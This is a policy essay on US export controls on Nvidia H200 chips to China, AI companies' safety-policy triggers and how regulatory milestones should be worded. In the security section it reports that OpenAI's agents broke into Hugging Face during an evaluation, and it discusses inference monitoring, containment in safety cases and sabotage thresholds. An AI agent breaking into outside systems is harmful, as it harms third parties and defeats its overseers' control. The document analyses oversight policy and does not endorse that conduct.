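US licences for Nvidia's H200 chips led to few deliveries at first. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The United States was licensing a wider group of buyers at the time (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*), and it eventually approved ten Chinese companies.

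China also limited H200 imports. It issued import licences case by case and required each company to keep most of its US-licensed allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips by mid-August (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*). Chinese officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models, and wanted companies to run the models on Chinese chips.

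In November, two people familiar with the matter said that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. By the calculation above, that stockpile has at least 60 percent of the computing power of Huawei's entire output for 2026.

The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If few H200s had reached Hong Kong by mid-July, most of the 600,000 must have arrived afterwards. But Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products (the family that includes the H200) to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that is $4,000 each, far too little for an H200. Nvidia may not have booked most of the chips as sales, or the sources' figure may be wrong.

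On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia did not explain why. Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200* reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told CNBC the company had stopped shipping the H200 anywhere, so it may have been retiring an old product.

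Even if all ten approved buyers had each received 10,000 chips in the mainland, the total would have been 100,000, a thirtieth of the exports in McGuire's scenario. An unknown number of chips also arrived through intermediaries. McGuire had called China's earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", but China continued to hold back the much better H200 for most of a year, which looks more like an effort to protect its own chipmakers.

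The outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether the decision was sound. Huawei's output fell short of the White House's forecast, which would have made large H200 exports a mistake by the administration's own reasoning. China's import limits prevented most of the harm, but US officials could not have counted on those limits in December 2025.

### The case for loosening before the rival is ready

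A government that waits until a rival's output is proven may be too late to keep the market. AI developers write and tune their code for particular chips. Each company that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips finds faults that Huawei can fix, and creates tools that make the next company's move easier. Sales also help fund Huawei's next design. On this argument, selling H200s in 2026 would keep Chinese developers on US software while Huawei's chips were still worse, but by 2029 there might be no buyers for H200s.

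Some evidence suggests that China's AI chip market is moving away from Nvidia. Baptista and Pan report that Nvidia's share of Chinese AI chip shipments was 34 percent in the first half of 2026, and that its shipments fell 44 percent from a year earlier. Shipments of graphics processors, the type Nvidia makes, fell 26 percent, while shipments of other AI chips rose nearly 80 percent. Huang says US policy handed a $50 billion market to Huawei.

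Customers sometimes return to Nvidia, however, as DeepSeek did after its training run on Ascend chips failed. Developers can also stay on Nvidia's software without its best chips. According to CNA, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that US rules allow. Keeping developers on Nvidia's software is therefore a reason to sell China some Nvidia chips, but not necessarily H200s.

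The claim that chip sales to China would slow investment in Huawei is weaker while Huawei can't meet demand. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says the company has no plans for large-scale exports because demand at home exceeds what it can make, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. If Huawei can sell every chip it finishes, an imported H200 mostly adds to China's computing power and replaces few Ascend sales. Imports could still push down Huawei's prices and leave it less to invest, but the Chinese government can prevent that by limiting imports, as it did in 2026.

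Exported chips also cannot be recalled. BIS could stop issuing licences once it learned that Huawei had fallen short, but the chips already in China would keep working for several years. Nobody could compare the forecast with IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 until those figures became public in October. By the end of September, at McGuire's assumed rate of 3 million a year, Nvidia would already have exported about 2.25 million H200s.

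Delaying exports can also do lasting harm, because a lost market can be hard to recover. But that harm builds up gradually and a government can shorten the delay at any time, whereas a shipment of chips does its full harm even if officials change their minds the next day.

### How sure should officials be?

The error-cost rule from the last section works here with the two mistakes swapped. Let *q* be the chance that the rival's output really will make the control ineffective, *W* the harm from loosening when it won't, and *D* the harm from a needless delay when it will. Loosening now has the lower expected cost when

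*q* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*)

If wrongly loosening controls does nine times as much harm as needlessly delaying, a government would loosen them only if there were at least a 90 percent chance that the rival's planned production was real. With the same weights, it would tighten controls on a 10 percent chance. It could therefore be right both to restrict tool sales to a Chinese plant because of its expansion plans and to ignore those plans when deciding whether to sell China chips.

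Someone who thinks that lost markets rarely return will put a higher cost on delay, and the bar falls:

| Harm from wrongful loosening | Harm from needless delay | Bar for loosening |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 9 | 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 9 | 18 | 33% |

*q* is the chance that Huawei makes enough chips, of good enough quality, that US exports would add little. It is easy to overestimate *q* by considering only whether Huawei will reach some number of chips. Suppose in December 2025 an official gave Huawei a 50 percent chance of making 2 million chips in 2026, and a 40 percent chance that those chips, if made, would be an adequate substitute for the H200. Then *q* is 20 percent, and the official should favour loosening only if delay would do more than four times as much harm as a mistaken sale.

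China's import limits don't much change the bar for loosening export controls, because they reduce the harm and the benefit of selling chips by roughly the same proportion. If China admits only a tenth of the chips, a mistaken sale does about a tenth of the harm, but the United States also keeps only about a tenth of the market it hoped to.

Selling a limited number of chips can be better than either extreme. Imagine that a tenth of the planned exports would keep enough developers on US software to halve the cost of delay, and that the harm from a mistake is proportional to the number of chips. At a *q* of 80 percent, the expected costs are:

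- full loosening: 0.2 × 9 = 1.8
- waiting: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- limited sales: (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.58

With these invented numbers, limited sales are the best choice for any *q* between about 64 and 94 percent. Part 768 has a procedure for approving limited sales. When an exporter challenges a licence refusal, a finding of foreign availability covers only the items, countries and quantities in that application. Under the regulation, a series of such approvals is not meant to remove the control bit by bit.

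### Who gains from a high forecast

A seller profits from looser controls even if the forecast used to justify them is wrong, and other people bear most of the harm from the error. It therefore has a reason to argue for loosening even when *q* is very low. The seller may still believe the forecast, as Unisys may have in 2002, when it was building a 32-processor server and may have thought its competitors were too.

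Sellers' claims can also be true, and officials who discount all of them will sometimes keep a control that has stopped working. GAO mentions that makers of chipmaking equipment once gave Commerce evidence that foreign competitors were selling to restricted destinations, and Commerce still rejected their case.

Huawei has reasons both to overstate and to understate its planned production. An ambitious roadmap can persuade Chinese customers to wait for the next Ascend chip, help Huawei win government support, and convince US officials that their controls have failed. But looser controls would bring in competing Nvidia chips, and a high production forecast might lead the United States to restrict more tools and memory. Huawei also claims that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but Kiến Thức notes that it gave no sales figures, and IDC ranked Nvidia ahead in the first half of the year.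 Huawei's admission that it can't meet demand deserves more weight, because it gives customers a reason to look elsewhere.

Governments have reasons to prefer the production estimate that supports their policy. An estimate of 200,000 chips supports the view that export controls are working, while an estimate of millions supports relaxing them. The same administration used both within six months. The estimates covered different years, but officials don't seem to have explained publicly why they expected production to increase at least tenfold.

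McGuire argues for keeping the controls, so he has a reason to underestimate Huawei's output. He partly addressed this by publishing his assumptions and testing a case with twice as many chips, in which his conclusion still held. This is more useful to a decision-maker than a single forecast from a neutral source, because it shows how wrong the forecast would have to be to change the decision.

Prices are harder to exaggerate than production plans. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on mainland China's unofficial market at the end of October 2026, roughly three times its price a year earlier, according to a person cited by CNA. Under Part 768, evidence that a country is not trying to buy an item from the West is a sign that it has enough of its own. Import limits and US controls also raise the price of H200s, so the price doesn't measure Huawei's shortfall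 exactly. But Chinese companies would be unlikely to pay that much for a chip two generations old if they could get enough comparable Ascends.

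## How should AI companies treat planned compute, their own and their rivals'?

AI companies' own safety policies include thresholds for tightening safeguards and for loosening them. A company can cite its own planned compute as a reason to test models earlier or guard them better, but it can also cite a rival's planned compute as a reason to loosen safeguards, arguing that holding back is pointless while someone else catches up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that touches on both questions. These policies are company promises, separate from the statutory training thresholds in Europe and the US states.

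### What triggers a company's own duties

None of the three companies takes on new duties just because it announces or opens a cluster. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, however much compute it has. The company must do an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway automated research.

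OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels of dangerous capability. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI had what it called preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but there doesn't seem to be a public replacement yet.

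The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is also based on what a model can do. The company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a critical capability level and, for some risks, before using it internally at large scale.

Earlier policies did count compute. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is compute multiplied by gains in the efficiency of training methods. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed for sixfold in 2024. These multiples applied to the compute used for a model, so a company could have built a cluster ten times larger without having to run new tests until it trained a model there.

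One of Anthropic's old rules allowed for future growth in compute. It called for tests with a sixfold buffer, so that they would give a warning well before a model reached a dangerous capability. If a company tests its current model and then moves to a cluster five times larger, a training run of the same length uses five times the compute, which is within the buffer. But if training methods also become three times as efficient, effective compute rises fifteenfold, which exceeds the buffer, so the earlier test no longer provides enough reassurance.

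Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of policy changes that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. Its current policy does not use a compute multiple as a trigger.

### Why more compute may not mean a more capable model

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that advances in reasoning sometimes let the company improve models "without major new training runs". A trigger tied to a new cluster would miss those improvements. It would also go off needlessly if the company used the cluster to serve existing models to customers.

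Anthropic's most serious threshold deliberately excludes progress that comes only from buying more compute. A model meets the threshold, and counts as "highly capable", if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause.

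OpenAI now favours a different measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared thresholds that use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity reflects improvements in training methods, which a chip count does not. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's scores, and nobody can measure the perplexity of a model that doesn't exist yet.

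### Security has to start before the cluster opens

Planned compute is a much better trigger for security work than for model tests, because a company can start protecting a training site before it trains a model there, but has no model to test until then.

A large training run takes a few months once the chips are running. Putting security in place often takes longer because it changes how the whole company works. In October 2024, Anthropic listed 17 groups of security controls planned for its next level of protection, from limits on who could access model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to sweeps of its offices for listening devices. Many were already in place, but Anthropic did not activate that level until May 2025.

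Suppose a cluster opens in month 12, its first big training run takes three months and the security upgrade takes seven. A company that starts the upgrade on opening day finishes the model in month 15 and the upgrade in month 19. For the four months in between, the model's weights would be easier to steal, and nobody can recall stolen weights. To finish the upgrade by opening day, the company has to start it in month 5. If the cluster then opens late, the company has spent the money early, but most of the controls also protect its existing sites, so it loses little.

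Adding security later disrupts other work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused research workloads that could run code or use tools with internet access. A month later, many of these workloads were still waiting for upgraded environments. OpenAI's Brockman said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

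Safeguards also need part of the new compute. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute used for monitored inference (running models). If a cluster of 1,000,000 H100-equivalents ran only monitored inference and the monitoring itself, the monitoring would use about 167,000 of them. A company that promises all of a planned cluster to customers will later have to break a contract or monitor less.

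### Safety cases before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants companies to make this argument earlier, during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

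According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the procedure works like this:

1. The training team documents how it will train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes, and the training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
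4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A new problem that could undermine the case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause all the affected runs.

A trigger at this point catches dangers that arise before release, such as the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before it moved to customers.

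The September proposal doesn't mention new clusters, but the containment part of the safety case covers the research infrastructure, so a team that moves a run to a new site would presumably have to redo that part. A bigger gap is that the proposal covers only reinforcement learning. As worded, it would let a company open a giant cluster and begin pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, without a safety case. Another gap is that everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. OpenAI's 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* went further in one respect, suggesting that it might become important to get independent review before training began, and for leading developers to limit how fast their training compute grew.

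### When may a rival's progress excuse weaker safeguards?

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The current policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations.

In the first case, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument about its own model. Anthropic must then match or exceed their precautions,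 and delay until it does.

If a rival is close behind and careless, neither commitment applies. Anthropic has still promised to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are now, and it says it would strongly consider pausing, though it would have no duty to.

A rival's announced cluster could be enough to end Anthropic's duty to delay, because the policy doesn't define "soon" or "significant" and ending the duty requires only a change in what Anthropic believes. The duty also begins only with clear evidence that *no* rival is close, so the burden of proof favours going ahead. Anthropic doesn't have to confirm that the rival's buildings or chips exist, although it could often check the buildings using satellite images and permits.

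Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the decision. If a major part of their reasoning is that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve the risk report, which must describe what Anthropic knows about its competitors. Outside review is mandatory only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The reviewers may publish their views after the decision.

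OpenAI's clause is much narrower. OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". The framework itself also covers a rival that has developed such a system without releasing it. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival.

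A cluster, announced or running, can't meet that test because it isn't an AI system. An announced model might, but a press release would hardly count as rigorous confirmation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision after an internal safety group advises it.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a vaguer condition. The company said its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others across the field adopt similar ones. Nobody can learn a rival's safety practices from its new cluster, and the framework sets out no procedure for confirming them.

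### A rival announces a cluster five times larger

Suppose a company has a highly capable model and is holding it back because its safety argument isn't finished. A rival with no such model announces a cluster five times the size of the company's own, due in twelve months. If the rival keeps to its schedule, trains for three months and tests for one, it will release a model in month 16.

| Date | Under Anthropic's policy | Under OpenAI's policy |
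|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The duty to delay ends if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead | No adjustment, because the rival has no high-risk system |
| Cluster opens, month 12 | The same test, with better evidence that the lead is shrinking | Still no adjustment |
| Rival releases a model, month 16 | If the model is highly capable, the lead is probably gone. Anthropic must match the rival's precautions if they are strong, and has no duty to delay if they are weak | If the model is high-risk and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust, subject to its other conditions |

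The announcement alone is a poor reason to stop waiting. If the company needs six more months to finish its safety argument, it will finish six months before the cluster opens. If it needs two years, the cluster could matter, but the company can keep working and decide when it has more information. The last buildings at Abilene were probably about four months late, and a similar delay here would push the rival's model to month 20.

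The size of the cluster is also a weak predictor of who will be ahead. If the rival's methods are only a fifth as efficient, five times the compute just brings it level. If its methods are better, it might produce a highly capable model on its existing chips in month 3, surprising a company that was tracking only the cluster's construction.

### Reasons and replies

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that one company's pause doesn't make the world safe. If careful developers stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second reason, which is that the old policy gave a company an incentive not to declare a model dangerous, because it might then have had to pause.

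The second reason is good. The first depends on a forecast, as Anthropic concedes when it says the situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic loosened its commitment because of what rivals would probably do, and the same kind of reasoning about supercomputers went wrong in 2002.

Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change at Anthropic, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that the company is responsible for that impression. But he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if others made no similar commitments. One critic replied in the post's LessWrong comments that going from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a "massive" change, and that Anthropic could have stated the condition from the start. The critic has a point,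 because employees, customers and governments may have relied on the original promise.

OpenAI's clause also drew criticism. Fortune (2025) quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, who saw a race to the bottom. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits that race but doesn't prevent it. If the rival's safeguards score 2 out of 10 and OpenAI's score 8, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still meet that requirement, though it would also have to show that the overall risk hadn't meaningfully risen.

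Events in 2026 weaken the claim that a company can't stop unless its rivals do. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, and said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said that safety incidents had not prompted the decision. But stopping for a few weeks is much easier than waiting a year while a rival finishes a cluster five times larger, which no leading company has yet had to do.

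## How should a milestone be written?

A milestone is a stated, checkable event that triggers a change in a rule, licence or commitment. Anthropic's duty to delay can end without a milestone, because it depends on whether the company still believes it has a "significant lead". Governments have written more specific rules for chip plants and data centres that don't exist yet, usually because they had to decide who would get subsidies, tariff relief or chips. These rules are useful precedents, partly because companies had a financial reason to look for gaps in them.

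The table below uses an invented loosening rule, under which the United States would sell more AI chips to a rival country once the rival could make enough comparable chips itself. The last row is a snap-back, a clause that restores a restriction if the condition for lifting it no longer holds.

| Choice | Weak wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To reflect the rival's progress in AI | To stop withholding chips that the rival can replace from its own production |
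| Quantity | Large-scale production of AI chips | 300,000 H100-equivalents, from chips with at least a stated memory bandwidth |
| Counting date | By 2028 | In any four consecutive quarters, counted on the last day of the fourth |
| Required stage | Capacity | Finished chips that customers have received and accepted |
| Duration | Reaches | With no quarter below 60,000 |
| Evidence | Credible reports | Two independent estimates with published data and methods |
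| Judge | If officials are satisfied | A named panel publishes its finding within 60 days, using the lower estimate |
| Consequence | Controls will be eased | BIS will license up to 50,000 H200s a quarter |
| Expiry | None | The milestone and any licensing under it lapse after three years unless BIS renews them |
| Snap-back | BIS may reconsider | Licensing stops if the four-quarter total is below 240,000 at the end of two consecutive quarters |

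### Purpose and quantity

Officials can use a milestone's purpose to decide what to measure and how to handle cases that the rule's author didn't foresee. If the aim is to stop withholding chips that the rival can replace, a half-built chip plant doesn't matter yet, and neither does a chip that the rival finished with smuggled memory.

The US CHIPS Act provided $39 billion in 2022 to increase chipmaking in the United States. According to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), each project has its own milestones, such as constructing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. The Commerce Department releases project funding only after a company proves that it has completed a milestone, and by April 2026 it had paid $13.1 billion. This rewards companies for finishing each stage. If a project has a production milestone, the department can withhold the money tied to it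 while the plant has machines but no output.

In August 2025, in exchange for a stake in Intel, the department removed the milestones that the company's six projects had not yet achieved. It also agreed to treat the projects as complete once Intel had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, the full amount of the award. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025) found that awards covered a median of only 14.2 percent of a project's expected capital cost, so a company can spend that much long before its plant is ready. Intel's Ohio plant, due to start production in 2030 or 2031, could count as complete years before it makes a chip. This definition may suit a government that mainly wants Intel to keep investing, but a threshold based on it would not measure the supply of chips.

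The CHIPS Act also limits how much its recipients can expand in China and other "foreign countries of concern", so the department had to define capacity. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Semiconductor manufacturing capacity* measures a chip plant's capacity in wafer starts per year and a packaging plant's in packages per year. Fixing the unit prevents a company from picking the one that makes its expansion look smallest. The unit is too broad for AI chips, because a wafer of phone processors counts the same as a wafer of AI dies.

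*Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), from NIST, the standards agency that runs the programme, defines a "material expansion" as an increase of more than 5 percent over the capacity written into the company's agreement. It usefully counts a "series" of additions as one. If the agreement records 100,000 wafer starts a year, a new production line that adds 4,000 is within the 5 percent limit, but a second such line takes the total increase to 8 percent and exceeds it. If each addition were tested separately, the company could keep expanding 4 percent at a time.

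In September 2023, NIST first defined expansion as an increase at an "existing facility". This could be read as leaving out new plants, even though the main point was to stop recipients from building them. Three months later, NIST added "any construction of a new facility" to the definition.

An H100-equivalent is a better unit than a wafer for the invented rule, but it doesn't account for memory. Huawei planned to ship enough Ascend 950PRs in 2026 to exceed the 300,000 in the table on their own, even though each has about half an H100's speed. But their slower memory makes them a poor replacement for the H200 on many tasks, so the better wording includes a minimum memory bandwidth.

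### Counting date and required stage

In January 2026, the United States and Taiwan agreed on tariff relief that depends on whether a plant is finished. According to the Commerce Department's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, Taiwanese companies building new US chip capacity may import up to 2.5 times "that planned capacity" free of national-security tariffs "during the approved construction period". When they finish, the allowance falls to 1.5 times the new capacity.

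For example, a company that plans a US plant for 20,000 wafers a month can import chips equal to 50,000 wafers a month tariff-free while it builds and 30,000 afterwards. If the finished plant runs at full capacity, it makes up the 20,000 difference, so the company's tariff-free supply to US customers stays the same.

If chips cost more to make in the United States than in Taiwan, the company earns more by prolonging construction. It could also announce a plant for 40,000 wafers, import 100,000 a month, and later decide to build only half of it. Commerce can limit delays by approving a short construction period, but the fact sheet doesn't give a maximum length or mention repaying tariffs on capacity the company never builds.

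The size of the larger allowance depends on whether it is based on planned or current capacity. Commerce's wording is "planned", but Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* describes the allowance as 2.5 times a company's *current* US capacity. For a company with 10,000 wafers a month running and 20,000 planned, the allowance would be 50,000 under Commerce's wording and 25,000 under Tom's Hardware's. The full text could not settle the matter when the deal was signed because, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade Investment* (2026), the two sides did not release it.

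There is also no experience of how companies use the allowances. In May, Taiwan's vice premier was still asking Washington to confirm them and expected to help companies negotiate individual quotas, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan seeks reassurances as U.S. weighs potential semiconductor tariffs* (2026). By October the United States was still preparing the tariff, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Planned U.S. chip tariffs to tie exemptions to local production* reported that Washington was expected to apply the same model to South Korea.

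A programme for aluminium has more detailed terms. Under the White House's *Further Strengthening Actions Taken to Adjust Imports of Aluminum* (2026), a company with an approved plan for a US plant can import aluminium at half the usual duty. The yearly limit is the plant's "reasonably anticipated annual output" when complete. Officials must consider whether the timeline, milestones and production forecast are reasonable, which should rule out the least realistic plans. But construction needn't start until 20 January 2029. A company that won approval in January 2027 for a plant of 100,000 tonnes a year could import about 200,000 tonnes at the lower rate before starting construction.

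Some rules use the start of construction as the milestone. A 35 percent US tax credit for chip plants applies only to projects that begin construction before 31 December 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. A deadline like this is easy to check and gets companies to commit, but it also favors a company that rushes to lay foundations in December over one that starts a better-prepared project in January.

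China reportedly used a percentage of completion as its milestone. According to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, regulators ordered state-funded data centres that were less than 30 percent complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Regulators would decide on more advanced projects case by case. This makes some sense, because changing a design costs less before the owner has built around a particular chip.

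The report doesn't say how regulators measure completion. Servers and networking make up about two thirds of the total in Epoch AI's cost model, which is based on US prices. A site with finished buildings and no servers would be:

- 100 percent complete by construction
- 32 percent complete by money spent
- 0 percent complete by chips installed

An owner that wanted to keep its Nvidia chips could try to get past 30 percent by paying suppliers early. It could also redefine the project. If 100 MW of a planned 500 MW campus is ready, the owner could call the first 200 MW a separate project and claim it is 50 percent complete instead of 20 percent. A better wording would fix the unit of measurement and the project's total size on the day the order took effect, for example "less than 30 percent of the IT power in the construction permit is ready for servers".

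### Duration, evidence and judge

How long a milestone's condition must last depends on what can happen in a short period. One good quarter of chip shipments might come from a stockpile, so a milestone that loosens rules should require several. A milestone that tightens rules on a data centre should have no waiting period, because if duties began only after 30 days of operation, the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi could complete about 25 training runs of 10^25 FLOPs before they applied.

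The CHIPS programme puts the burden of evidence on the company that wants the money. The aluminium programme also lets the government require reports audited by an outside firm. Both work because the applicant holds the records and loses something if it withholds them. A loosening milestone about a rival's chips is harder to enforce because the rival has no duty to disclose its records. Whoever writes the milestone has to rely on outside estimates and define when they count as independent. If two teams both rely on SemiAnalysis for the rival's memory output, they have in effect made one estimate of it. The rule could require each team to list its sources and bar both from using the same one for the number that limits output.

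A company's own plans shouldn't count as evidence of shipments either, although half of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei is based on them. The panel in the invented rule would have to wait for evidence that customers had received the chips.

Whoever judges whether a milestone has been met should have little stake in the result. After the Intel deal, the US government owned shares in Intel, whose milestones it had removed, so it had a financial interest in the company's success as well as a duty to enforce the award. The US approvals for the Gulf raise a similar problem. In November 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS, part of the same department, would monitor.

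Each approval covers about 119,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what Epoch AI expects in Abu Dhabi's first 200 MW. Approving a limited batch works well for a site still under construction, because BIS can see where the first chips go before it licenses more. This approach rewards companies for security and reporting, and a company doesn't automatically get a larger batch by announcing a large campus. A company could still game the process by protecting later sites less carefully than the first.

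The public can't tell whether the companies have met the requirements, because the statement doesn't list them or specify what would allow the next batch to be sold. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, calls the sale a core part of a policy of "compute diplomacy". That role gives US officials a reason to overlook a missed condition. A better wording would name the security standard, require an inspection of the first batch once it is in use, and have someone outside the negotiations publish whether the company passed.

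G42 also promised that what it builds in the UAE, "we will continue to match in the US" (Gulf News, *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*). The promise doesn't specify a unit or a deadline, so G42 could keep it by matching dollars, megawatts or chips, and with a US site that opens years after the Emirati one. A usable version would be "for every 100 MW in service in the UAE, G42 will have 100 MW in service in the United States within 12 months".

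### Consequence, expiry and snap-back

The CHIPS awards separate a late project from a failed one by using three dates:

- The *anticipated completion date* is a forecast, and a company that misses it loses nothing.
- The *due date* is the last day on which completing the milestone still earns the payment attached to it.
- The *clawback date* is the deadline for the whole project. If the company misses it, the government may demand its earlier payments back.

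A company whose plant runs three months behind can therefore continue without a crisis, while one whose plant never opens may have to repay. GAO found that by April 2026 companies had completed every required milestone by its due date, although some were behind their anticipated schedules. The dates can move, however, which makes that record less impressive. One company agreed with Commerce to finish two projects two years later, and all three types of date changed. It told GAO that the delay let it add a project elsewhere that it could open sooner, which may be a good trade. But if every deadline is negotiable, the clawback date isn't much of a threat. Whoever writes the milestone could allow one extension, require published reasons for it, and reduce the benefit during the extra time.

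The penalty for missing a milestone also affects how honestly companies plan. In the aluminium programme, the government can end the tariff relief if a company is "substantially failing" to meet its commitments. It can recover relief already given only in cases of fraud or deliberate deception, so a company that made an honest but unrealistic forecast would keep what it had saved. Requiring companies to repay the relief on any output they failed to deliver would give them a reason to forecast conservatively. The CHIPS limit on foreign expansion is much harsher, since the Commerce Department can take back the entire award after a violation.

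Under the hypothetical loosening rule, BIS licenses at most 50,000 H200s a quarter instead of removing the limit, so the rival gets at most 200,000 chips from a mistake that lasts a year.

The milestone lapses after three years because its numbers go out of date. If AI chips become three times as fast, the rival could reach 300,000 H100-equivalents with 100,000 chips while falling further behind the United States. Officials would then sell better chips to a country that still couldn't supply its own market.

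### The loosening milestone, quarter by quarter

The rival ships 40,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter, then 70,000, 90,000 and 110,000. The four-quarter total is 310,000, but the milestone is not met because the first quarter is below 60,000. It is met after the fifth quarter, when 80,000 replaces the 40,000 in the four-quarter total and raises it to 350,000. In the rest of the table, the rival's memory supplier has problems.

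| Quarter | Shipped | Latest four quarters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 110,000 | 310,000 | Fails, because quarter 1 was below 60,000 |
| 5 | 80,000 | 350,000 | Passes; licensing begins |
| 6 | 40,000 | 320,000 | Licensing continues |
| 7 | 30,000 | 260,000 | Licensing continues |
| 8 | 50,000 | 200,000 | First total below 240,000 |
| 9 | 60,000 | 180,000 | Second total below 240,000; licensing stops |

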